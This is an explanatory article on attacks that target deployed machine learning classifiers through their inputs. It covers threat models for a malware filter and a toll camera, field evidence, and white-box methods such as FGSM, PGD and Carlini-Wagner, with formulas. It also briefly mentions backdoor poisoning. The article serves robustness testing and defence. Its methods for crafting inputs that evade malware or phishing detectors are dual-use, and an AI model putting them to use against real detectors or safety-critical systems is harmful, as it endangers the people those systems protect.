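# Attacks on deployed machine learning systems through their inputs: evasion, targeted misclassification and availability attacks

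## What it means to attack a model through its inputs

A deployed machine learning model receives a steady supply of inputs, such as camera frames, email attachments, sensor readings or requests to a website. These inputs, together with their order, timing and source, form the model's input stream. Someone who can shape part of that stream can try to make the model fail without changing the model or breaking into the computer that runs it. Such attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, a research field that also covers tampering with training and stealing data or models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

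### From an input to an action

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit labelled examples. Once the model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed, and it is a function from inputs to scores.

Take a camera in a car that reads traffic signs. The input $x$ is a picture, an array of pixel values. The model turns it into one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. Suppose a clean stop sign gets 0.93 for "stop", 0.04 for "speed limit 80" and 0.03 spread over everything else. The software around the model picks the highest score and compares it with a threshold, say 0.70. Since 0.93 clears the threshold, the decision is "stop", and the control software acts on it by braking. If no class clears the threshold, the system reports no sign.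 With $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the decision is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k s_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k s_k(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no sign} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attacker controls $x$ at one end of this chain and cares about the action at the other end, so an attack can succeed without changing the top-ranked class. For example, if the attacker lowers the score for "stop" from 0.93 to 0.65, "stop" is still the top-ranked class, but its score is now below the threshold and the car drives on.

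A misread stop sign may change nothing if the car also carries a map that marks the junction as a stop, but it may cause a crash at an unmapped junction. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how the same model error can be irrelevant to operations in one setting and critical in another. The number of misread images therefore does not by itself measure harm.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, and evasion is the use of such inputs against a model in service. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the field's well-known cases. But the cases they describe of evasion by real offenders involve face recognition and phishing pages, so the traffic sign is best taken as a research demonstration.

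### Deployment, training and theft

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, wrote the difference between attacking a finished model and attacking its training as a pair of games. In the deployment-time game the defender chooses a training procedure $H$ and applies it to data $X$ drawn from a distribution $P_T$, which yields the model $f = H(X)$. The attacker then chooses the distribution $P_E$ that supplies the inputs in service, using whatever he knows about $X$ and $f$. The total cost is

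$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y),$$

where $E$ is the set of inputs drawn from $P_E$, $y$ is the right answer for each and $C$ is the cost of answering $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. Many learning methods assume that $P_E$ and $P_T$ are the same. The attacker breaks that assumption, which is why 99% accuracy on ordinary test pictures guarantees little about pictures that somebody selected because the model fails on them.

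In the training-time game the attacker also influences $P_T$, and therefore $f$ itself. This is called poisoning. For instance, the attacker might slip mislabelled photographs into the sign reader's training data. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker first trains the model to associate some mark, perhaps a small yellow square, with "speed limit 80", and later sticks the square on a real stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and deployment inputs. An investigator who finds an odd sticker on a sign cannot tell from the sticker alone whether it exploits an untampered model or triggers a backdoor.

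Attacks through inputs are even harder to separate from poisoning when a system keeps learning from the inputs it receives. In one scenario from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer takes the words of a planned sales pitch, reorders them into harmless messages and sends those first. A filter that looks only at which words occur, and that retrains on the harmless messages as legitimate mail, may then let the pitch through. This counts as poisoning because the damage is to the retrained model, even though everything arrived by email.

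Stealing data or a model does not change the model's answers. NIST calls this privacy compromise, which covers finding out whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), rebuilding training data from information the model reveals (data reconstruction) and recovering the model's design or parameters (model extraction). These attacks can also use ordinary queries, all of which the model may answer correctly. Extraction still matters for evasion, because an attacker with a copy of the sign reader can practise on it.

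### What the attacker can get out of it

An attacker who seeks an untargeted error will accept any wrong answer. If $x'$ is the altered picture of a stop sign, the attacker needs only $\hat{y}(x') \neq \text{stop}$, so "no sign" works as well as "yield". A targeted misclassification is a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, meaning $\hat{y}(x') = t$, where $t$ is perhaps "speed limit 80". Every targeted misclassification is also an error, so it is at least as hard to achieve as an untargeted one under the same limits on what the attacker may change. For a spam filter with two classes, the two goals are the same, since each message has exactly one wrong answer. For a sign reader with forty classes, which wrong answer it gives can affect whether anyone gets hurt, since a car will still slow down if a stop sign is classified as "yield".

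An attacker can also delay a model's correct answer. Latency attacks do this with inputs that make the model do far more computation than ordinary inputs of the same size. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so if a correct "stop" comes one second late, the car will have travelled about 14 metres too far.

An attacker can also cause a flood of errors, none of which matters much on its own. For example, a car's camera might keep reading posters along a commuter route as stop signs. After the tenth needless braking, the driver might switch the system off and lose its correct answers along with the wrong ones. Barreno and colleagues recognized early that users who notice failures may lose confidence in a system and abandon it, while failures that nobody notices can carry even greater risks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has entries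 both for eroding confidence in a model and for chaff, meaning inputs sent to raise false detections and use up reviewers' time. A test that counts errors on single pictures would miss the latency attack and understate the harm from the flood, which comes from how people respond as errors pile up.

### Integrity and availability, in two vocabularies

Security engineers classify attacks by the property that the attacker violates. The literature describes this in two ways, which readers need to distinguish.

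Vassilev and colleagues give NIST's definitions for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or estimate rather than generate text or images. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that fit the attacker's objective. An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An energy-latency attack is a kind of availability attack that exploits the way performance depends on hardware and model optimisations. It cancels the benefit of the hardware optimisations, which increases delay, temperature and energy consumption. The attacker needs only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see answers but know nothing else about the model.

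Under this scheme evasion is an integrity violation. For predictive AI, the availability heading holds poisoning and energy-latency attacks, so an attacker who has only the inputs to work with can breach availability by slowing the model down and in no other listed way. Universal perturbations show how far this goes. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to most images and that makes the model misclassify them, so it spoils answers almost across the board, and yet NIST treats it under evasion. Poisoning that ruins the model's answers across the board goes under availability. (The scheme is looser for generative AI, where prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into a model's input, appears under availability as well as integrity. The index of attack types at the front also calls for a little care: according to the publication page of Vassilev and colleagues,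 the page that holds most of it contains an error awaiting a future revision.)

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the older scheme with network intrusion detectors in mind. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences training, whether he is after particular inputs or any that will serve, and whether he violates integrity or availability. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives (normal traffic flagged as an intrusion), that the system becomes "effectively unusable". This distinction does not depend on when the attacker acts. In the paper's example of an availability attack against a finished detector, the attacker knows where the boundary between the classes lies and manipulates normal traffic until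 it is classified as an intrusion. The 2010 version of the scheme tied integrity to false negatives and described availability attacks as denial of service, usually through false positives.

Applied to a spam filter, the definitions come apart like this:

| What happens | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded spam message reaches the inbox | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
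| Altered inputs make an untampered filter reject most legitimate mail | Integrity, as evasion | Availability | Availability |
| Poisoned training data lead to the same rejections | Availability | Availability | Availability |
| Costly inputs hold up all mail, with no message misclassified | Availability, as energy-latency | Outside the definition, which counts only errors | Availability |

The second row causes the most confusion, and the older usage persists. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) defines an availability attack as one that causes a large number of misclassifications. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) covers both usages by defining it as an attack that makes a model or service unusable or unreliable for legitimate users. Anyone comparing two papers on "availability" needs to check whether the results measure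 errors or response time. The wide sense is probably the practical one for a system's operator. It includes any attack that stops users from getting timely, usable answers, whether by slowing the system or by causing many errors.

"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted when it aims at one particular input or a small set of them, and use "indiscriminate" for the opposite. In much of the later work on evasion, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) separated the two meanings, using "attack specificity" for whose inputs the attacker goes after and "error specificity" for which mistake he wants. They also warn about the clash of terms in a footnote. NIST's taxonomy still uses "targeted" in both senses, for a chosen class when it discusses evasion and for a small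 set of chosen inputs when it discusses poisoning.

The two senses of "targeted" are independent. An attacker who wants the stop sign at one junction misread as anything else mounts a targeted attack in the 2006 sense but an untargeted one in the evasion sense. The reverse is true of an attacker who wants stop signs everywhere read as "speed limit 80". The phrase "targeted misclassification" avoids the ambiguity because it refers to the answer the attacker chose.

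### A short history

The earliest work on these attacks concerned spam filters. At a conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then using it to find words that would get spam past the first. Dalvi and colleagues that same year, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past linear classifiers (models that add up a weight for each feature) while keeping the message readable. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work and reject the common belief that it began in 2014 with image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but Barreno and colleagues describe that line of work as concerning malicious errors in training data, which would make it a precursor of poisoning. In practice, spammers began putting their text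 inside images in 2005. When filters started extracting the text, spammers added random noise to defeat the extraction.

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently found an effective general method for finding inputs that fool a model. They treated the search as an optimisation problem and followed the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. Biggio's group applied the method to classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, including small neural networks. Szegedy's group applied it to deep networks for image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see were enough, and coined the term "adversarial example".

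Attacks that slow a model down took longer to attract attention. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues could give only hypothetical examples of availability attacks on a trained model, such as a spammer sending masses of pictures to a filter that runs computationally intensive image analysis. They suspected that attackers had easier ways to cause denial of service. Sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible, appeared in 2020.

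## Listing who could attack, through what, and to what end

Nobody can test a deployed model against every conceivable attacker, so testing starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) list the four elements researchers usually include: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that researchers tend to apply all four to the model alone, when a real attacker faces a whole system. In some network intrusion detectors, for example, traffic that matches a known attack signature takes a separate path and never reaches a model.

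### Five questions, in order

The list should start with the real-world outcome the attacker wants, such as malware running on an accountant's laptop or a lorry paying only a car's toll. A model error may be only one step toward that outcome. A phishing page, which imitates a known brand to collect passwords, can evade a detector and still fail if no visitor enters a password. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of pages that had evaded a security company's working detector, without telling them that the study concerned phishing. Some well-crafted pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants recognized the clumsy ones, even though the detector had missed both kinds. Some attackers instead want to trigger false alarms, which can cause a security system to wipe important data,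 as Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) mention in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*.

The next step is to follow an input from the world to the model and mark every point where an outsider can reach it: the scene, the sensor, a file, the network, a request to the service, and any upstream feed (data that another organisation supplies). The list should also include ordinary break-ins. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a National Academies study for the US Air Force, puts cyber access to the data, model or software first among the likely risks. Someone who can log in to a mail gateway and mark a file as trusted doesn't need to disguise it. The chapter also warns that an adversary can attack without touching any computer, by changing the scene.

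The third question is what the attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, and black-box access is its opposite, but researchers use both labels loosely. The papers that Apruzzese and colleagues collected differ on whether a "white-box" attacker has the training data. It is safer to state separately whether the attacker knows the training data, input features, model design, parameters, the answers the system returns, and the defences around it. A model that ships inside a product is hard to keep secret. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) reports that more than 87% of the Android apps built on one common machine learning library were structurally similar to each other, and that researchers successfully attacked all ten apps they picked as representative. Apruzzese and colleagues use the term "invisible" for systems at the other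 extreme, where outsiders get feedback late or not at all and may not know whether a model was involved.

Then comes the question of what the attacker can change without spoiling their own purpose. Malware has to run after the disguise, and a phishing page has to look like the brand. For an original input $x$, the inputs open to the attacker form a set

$$A(x) = \{x' : \text{the attacker can turn } x \text{ into } x', \text{ and } x' \text{ still serves the attacker's purpose}\}.$$

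Many laboratory tests replace $A(x)$ with the set of all $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$, which is easier to compute. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the test allows. The two sets can differ greatly. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies, covering malicious network traffic, malicious domains and phishing, in which attacks designed for data that varies smoothly, such as images, produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

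Last is cost. Suppose a method costs $F$ to build and $c$ per attempt, succeeds with probability $p$, and brings in $V$ per success. Over $n$ attempts it pays if

$$n(pV - c) > F.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a phisher puts up 5,000 pages a year, of which 10% get past the detector and earn $50 each. A tool that optimises pages against the detector costs $20,000 and raises the share to 12%. The 100 extra successes earn only $5,000, so the tool loses money. With 50,000 pages, it earns an extra $50,000 and is worth building. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2022 exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the related point that the optimisation is cheap compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark.

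People's time also costs money. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues found from the submission history that the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack is better if judged by queries, but an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-place team's. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

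### A malware filter and a roadside camera

The table lists answers to these questions for two imaginary systems, a filter that scores email attachments at a company's mail gateway and a toll camera that sorts vehicles into classes and bills their owners.

| Question | Malware filter | Roadside toll camera |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do with a score? | Blocks high scores, sends middling ones to an analyst, delivers the rest | Bills the owner for the top-ranked class: motorcycle, car, van or lorry |
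| Who is the main attacker, and what outcome do they want? | A criminal gang wants its program to run on an employee's computer | A haulier wants to pay the car toll for a lorry |
| Which error brings that about? | "Harmless", the only wrong answer | "Car"; "van" saves less, and "no vehicle" may prompt a manual check |
| Who else might attack? | A gang that wants analysts too busy to notice a real intrusion | Opponents of the toll who want so many wrong bills that the operator gives up |
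| Scene | No contact | Anyone can alter a vehicle or place objects by the road |
| Sensor | No contact | A passer-by can cover, soil or dazzle the lens |
| File | The sender controls every byte | Only staff can reach stored images |
| Network | The sender chooses when and how much to send | An intruder in the roadside cabinet could replace the video feed |
| Request | No public scoring service, but the gang may buy the same product | No way to submit a picture |
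| Upstream feed | The vendor's list of trusted programs | The vehicle register, which the haulier cannot edit |
| What does the attacker know? | Possibly everything in a purchased copy; from the company itself, a bounced message or silence | The camera's position, the toll classes, and a bill some days later |
| What must survive the change? | The program works and an employee is willing to open it | The lorry is roadworthy, carries its load and does not interest the police |
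| What is free to change? | Unused parts of the file, packaging, file type, wording | Panels, stickers, dirt, covers, time of day |
| What does it cost? | Very little per message; one design may work at many companies | Materials and a driver's time; a fine if someone notices |
| How fast can the attacker adapt? | Within hours | After each bill |
| Which tests come first? | Altered files that still run, first with full access and then with answers only; files that take long to analyse; a burst of doubtful files | Altered lorries at the real site, by day and by night; roadside objects that cause false readings; a replayed feed |

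Sometimes one row rules out an attack. If the billing software checks the camera's output against the vehicle register, the haulier gains nothing from a misclassified lorry unless the number plate is also false. A tester should then test the model and the register check together, because a high error rate for the model alone would overstate the haulier's chance of success.

The rows on cost and outcome determine how to score a test. Suppose an altered input works 5% of the time against either system. The gang needs to infect only one computer. If it sends 20 messages and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The haulier needs the trick to work routinely. If each misreading saves €10, a 5% success rate saves an average of 50 cents a trip, which barely covers the price of the stickers. The tester should therefore report the chance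 of at least one success for the malware filter and the average success rate for the camera.

The tester's access should match what the attacker is assumed to know. A gang with a purchased copy of the filter can experiment in private for as long as it likes, so full access is a fair assumption. It is still useful to measure how much the attack depends on that access. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the main attack uses the model's gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, then tries several candidates and keeps the best one. For an attacker without gradients, the paper assumes much the same search with candidates picked at random. A tester can run both versions to see how much protection comes from keeping the parameters secret, which is little if the random search does nearly as well.

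Physical tests suit the camera because researchers were demonstrating attacks on cameras as recently as 2026, and the haulier can change the scene but not individual pixels. A test that edits pixels in a stored picture represents an intruder who has already reached the roadside cabinet. That intruder would probably find it easier to replace the whole video feed.

### What attackers have done in the field

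Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers use the gradient methods that dominate the research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning phishing detector was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to sort them.

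The vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small part of the remainder, the researchers found evasion by cropping, masking or blurring images, but no sign that attackers had used gradients. These crude tricks were decades old and still worked against a modern detector. Vassilev and colleagues give different counts for this case, 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples.

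A second case study, of Facebook's spam detection, suggests one reason a gradient might not help an attacker much. The system has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The early layers stop attacks that rely on volume, including those that learn by sending many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers have to get past all four layers, and they see the outcome only after a delay.

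More recent field data fit this picture, with some caveats. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025), Ji, Lee and colleagues collected real phishing sites from July 2021 to July 2023, ran seven detectors on a selection of 451,514, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no login form, which one type of detector looks for, and others had logos that resembled harmless ones. Others had simple changes, such as "facebook" rewritten in capitals in a different font. But these were research detectors, which the phishers may never have encountered, so an undetected page is better evidence of a weakness in the detector than of an intent to exploit it. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, avoids this problem by studying messages that had passed every security layer at five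 companies over ten months, but its sample contains only messages that a recipient noticed and reported.

Attackers' intent is clearer in face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's photographs. The count includes only the attempts ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud.

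The well-known malware and email cases come from researchers. In 2019 researchers found a universal evasion of the security company Cylance's malware detection model, meaning a change that worked across many malicious files. Others trained a shadow model, a stand-in for Proofpoint's email protection model, and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Palo Alto Networks reported evasions of two detectors, one for the traffic between malware and its controllers and one for the domain names that botnets generate. Vassilev and colleagues class all of these as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. They are evidence that commercial products had exploitable weaknesses, but not of how often criminals exploit them.

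Surveys can help show whether the attacks researchers study are possible at real companies. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 43-question survey of 271 people who work with AI, covering who can reach their data and models. All six attack types considered, including evasion, were possible in at least one case. But outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all, and research on black-box evasion often assumed an unrealistic number of queries. The respondents were recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the survey's exact percentages may not hold for industry in general.

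### What missing reports can show

The claim that attackers get by without gradients is more widespread than the evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it shouldn't count as a second observation.

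The phishing evidence is also limited because the analysts saw only pages that the detector was unsure about. Draganovic and colleagues describe how a detector of this kind blocks pages with a high phishing score, passes those with a low one and queues the ones in between for a person to review. A good optimised attack would lower the score enough for the page to pass without review, so the queue is more likely to collect clumsy evasions than successful ones. Even an analyst who has the altered page may be unable to tell whether its maker followed a gradient or guessed.

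How much silence should change one's mind depends on how likely a report would be if the attacks were happening. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that they are, and $m$ the probability of seeing no report even so. Leaving aside false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1 - \pi)}.$$

With a starting probability of $\pi = 0.5$, if such attacks would come to light only one time in ten, then $m = 0.9$ and the probability falls only to 47%. If they would come to light nine times in ten, it falls to 9%. Optimised evasion of a spam or malware filter seems closer to the first case, because the victim may never learn that a model was involved. An attack that made cars run stop signs would leave crashes for investigators to examine, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence in that case.

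Companies that don't look for attacks will also report few of them. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Apruzzese and colleagues summarize, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning. When Grosse and others asked practitioners in 2022 about countermeasures, the general reply was "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about their own result, comparing proof that nobody uses gradients to a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for an impossible proof. They call for forensic methods that could recognize adversarial examples. The field evidence firmly supports testing crude tricks first, but it is too weak to justify leaving out optimised ones, especially where attackers can get a copy of the model.

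### Two common faults

The first is a budget that constrains no real attacker. Image tests often let every pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The haulier can't adjust every pixel that finely through paint, weather and a lens. But the haulier can easily make a black panel that covers 5% of the picture, which the test forbids because it can change the pixels under it by as much as 255. A small $\varepsilon$ would not have covered the masks and wigs at ID.me either. In malware, changing one byte by 1 may break the program, while adding a megabyte of unused data at the end may leave it working.

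Attacks can appear less damaging when tests hold the attacker to realistic limits. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested phishing detectors against 12 evasion attacks and found that the realistic ones reduced performance by 3 to 10%. Their most realistic attacks had no significant effect on some of the detectors. These figures are more useful to an operator than a result showing that performance falls to zero under changes no phisher could make. Small-$\varepsilon$ tests with full access are still useful as a worst-case check on the model, provided nobody presents the results as a forecast of what criminals will achieve.

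The second fault is to assume that the attacker never adapts. Suppose a gang sends 20 variants of a malicious file in equal numbers, and the filter stops 19 of them, or 95% of the attack. The next day the gang sends only the variant that got through, and the filter blocks nothing. Tests with a fixed collection of old attacks would measure the 95% but not the later failure. Vassilev and colleagues note that published defences have a history of failing in this way once somebody designs an adaptive attack against them. A threat model should therefore record what feedback the attacker gets and how soon, as the table does, and the tester should have the same chance to try again.

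## Testing with full access to the model

A tester who holds the model's parameters can compute how each feature of an input affects the output and use this to search for the worst input within a budget. If the search succeeds, the tester has an input that proves the failure. If it fails, either no such input exists or the search was too weak to find it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness and warn that the bound may be useless if the attacks often fail.

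### One step along the gradient

The search is easiest to follow for a linear model. Take a filter that computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and blocks a file when the score is above zero. If an attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to lower every feature that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raise every feature that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. The lowest score within reach is then

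$$s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each feature shifts the score by only 0.0005, but together they shift it by 0.5, which is enough to turn +0.3 into −0.2. If each feature instead goes up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.016, so a test with random noise would almost never reveal this weakness.

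Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried the attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits, because the originals are almost pure black and white.

A neural network has no single weight per feature, but its gradient at a given input serves the same purpose, since it gives the weights of the linear function that best matches the network close to that input. The tester first needs a number to push up or down. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the model's score for the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as the score for the correct class falls. The fast gradient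 sign method (FGSM) changes every feature by the full budget in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) \quad \text{for any error,}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big) \quad \text{for a chosen answer } t.$$

The first formula raises the loss for the correct class, and the second lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. For a two-class linear model, the step is exactly the worst case. For a neural network, it is an often good guess based on the slope at the starting point. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on the full set of ten digits, a neural network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

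### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any feature that has left the permitted range back to its edge. For a chosen answer, the plus sign becomes a minus and $t$ replaces $y$, as before. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. After four steps upwards it stands at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, because other pixels have changed in the meantime, the pixel can go back down. FGSM has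 no way to correct itself like this.

The search can still get stuck, so testers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search from several others. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues show how much the extra effort can matter for two networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

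| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | Not given |

Testing with FGSM alone gives an MNIST error rate of 4.4%, but taking 2,000 gradient steps per image raises it to 10.7%.

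No fixed number of steps is enough for every model, so a tester should plot the loss and the robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack) against the number of steps, and continue until both are flat. Even then, the search may have missed a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although the runs ended at points far apart. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better points. Three years later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that this was too optimistic for the usual form of PGD. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few steps, below the value that an adjustable step size can reach.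 A long run is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong, and a tester should vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

Croce and Hein also blame the cross-entropy loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with ten classes. One altered image lowers the score for the correct class to 30%, but the highest-scoring wrong class has only 20%, so the model still classifies the image correctly. A second altered image leaves the correct class at 35%, but one wrong class reaches 57%, so the model misclassifies it. The cross-entropy loss is higher for the first image (1.196 against 1.057), so a search that maximises it would select the failed attack. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

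### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner built their attack around this gap. They also reversed the usual question: instead of fixing a budget and looking for an error, they looked for the smallest change that produces the answer they wanted. Their method works on the logits $Z_k$, which are the raw numbers that the network produces for each class before it converts them into scores that add up to 1. For changes measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, the tester looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

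$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta).$$

For a chosen answer $t$,

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\Big),$$

and for any error the roles are exchanged:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'), \; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is positive as long as the attack is failing. The constant $c$ balances the two. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the search finds an error but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest value of $c$ that worked, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(v) + 1)$ and searched over $v$, which can take any value. They also compared seven versions of $f$. The quality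 of the examples differed by a factor of three between the best version and the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had recommended most often.

The number $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong class must lead in the logits. It matters when the software around the model applies a threshold, as the car in the earlier example does at 0.70. If only "stop" and "speed limit 80" have appreciable scores on an altered stop sign, and "speed limit 80" barely leads, it scores about 0.5 and the system reports no sign. To reach 0.70, it needs a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so a tester should set $\kappa$ to at least that. If the attacker's goal is "no sign", the tester should minimise the highest score instead.

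Since this method returns a distance for each image, the tester can estimate robust accuracy at every budget $\varepsilon$ from one set of runs by counting the images whose smallest successful change is larger than $\varepsilon$. PGD needs a new run for each budget but usually takes much less computation.

### Any error or a chosen answer

The stop sign had a score of 0.93 for "stop" and 0.04 for "speed limit 80". The gap in logits between them is $\ln(0.93/0.04)$, or about 3.1. If "yield" scores 0.001, its gap is about 6.8. An attacker who wants any error can close whichever gap is easiest, while one who wants "yield" has to close that particular gap and also keep "yield" ahead of every other class. Where the network is roughly linear, the budget per feature needed to reach class $t$ is at least

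$$\varepsilon_t \approx \frac{Z_y(x) - Z_t(x)}{\lVert \nabla Z_y(x) - \nabla Z_t(x) \rVert_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the differences in slope. The budget needed for any error is the smallest $\varepsilon_t$ over all the wrong classes. A chosen answer is no harder than any error if the attacker happens to want the nearest class, and it may be much harder otherwise.

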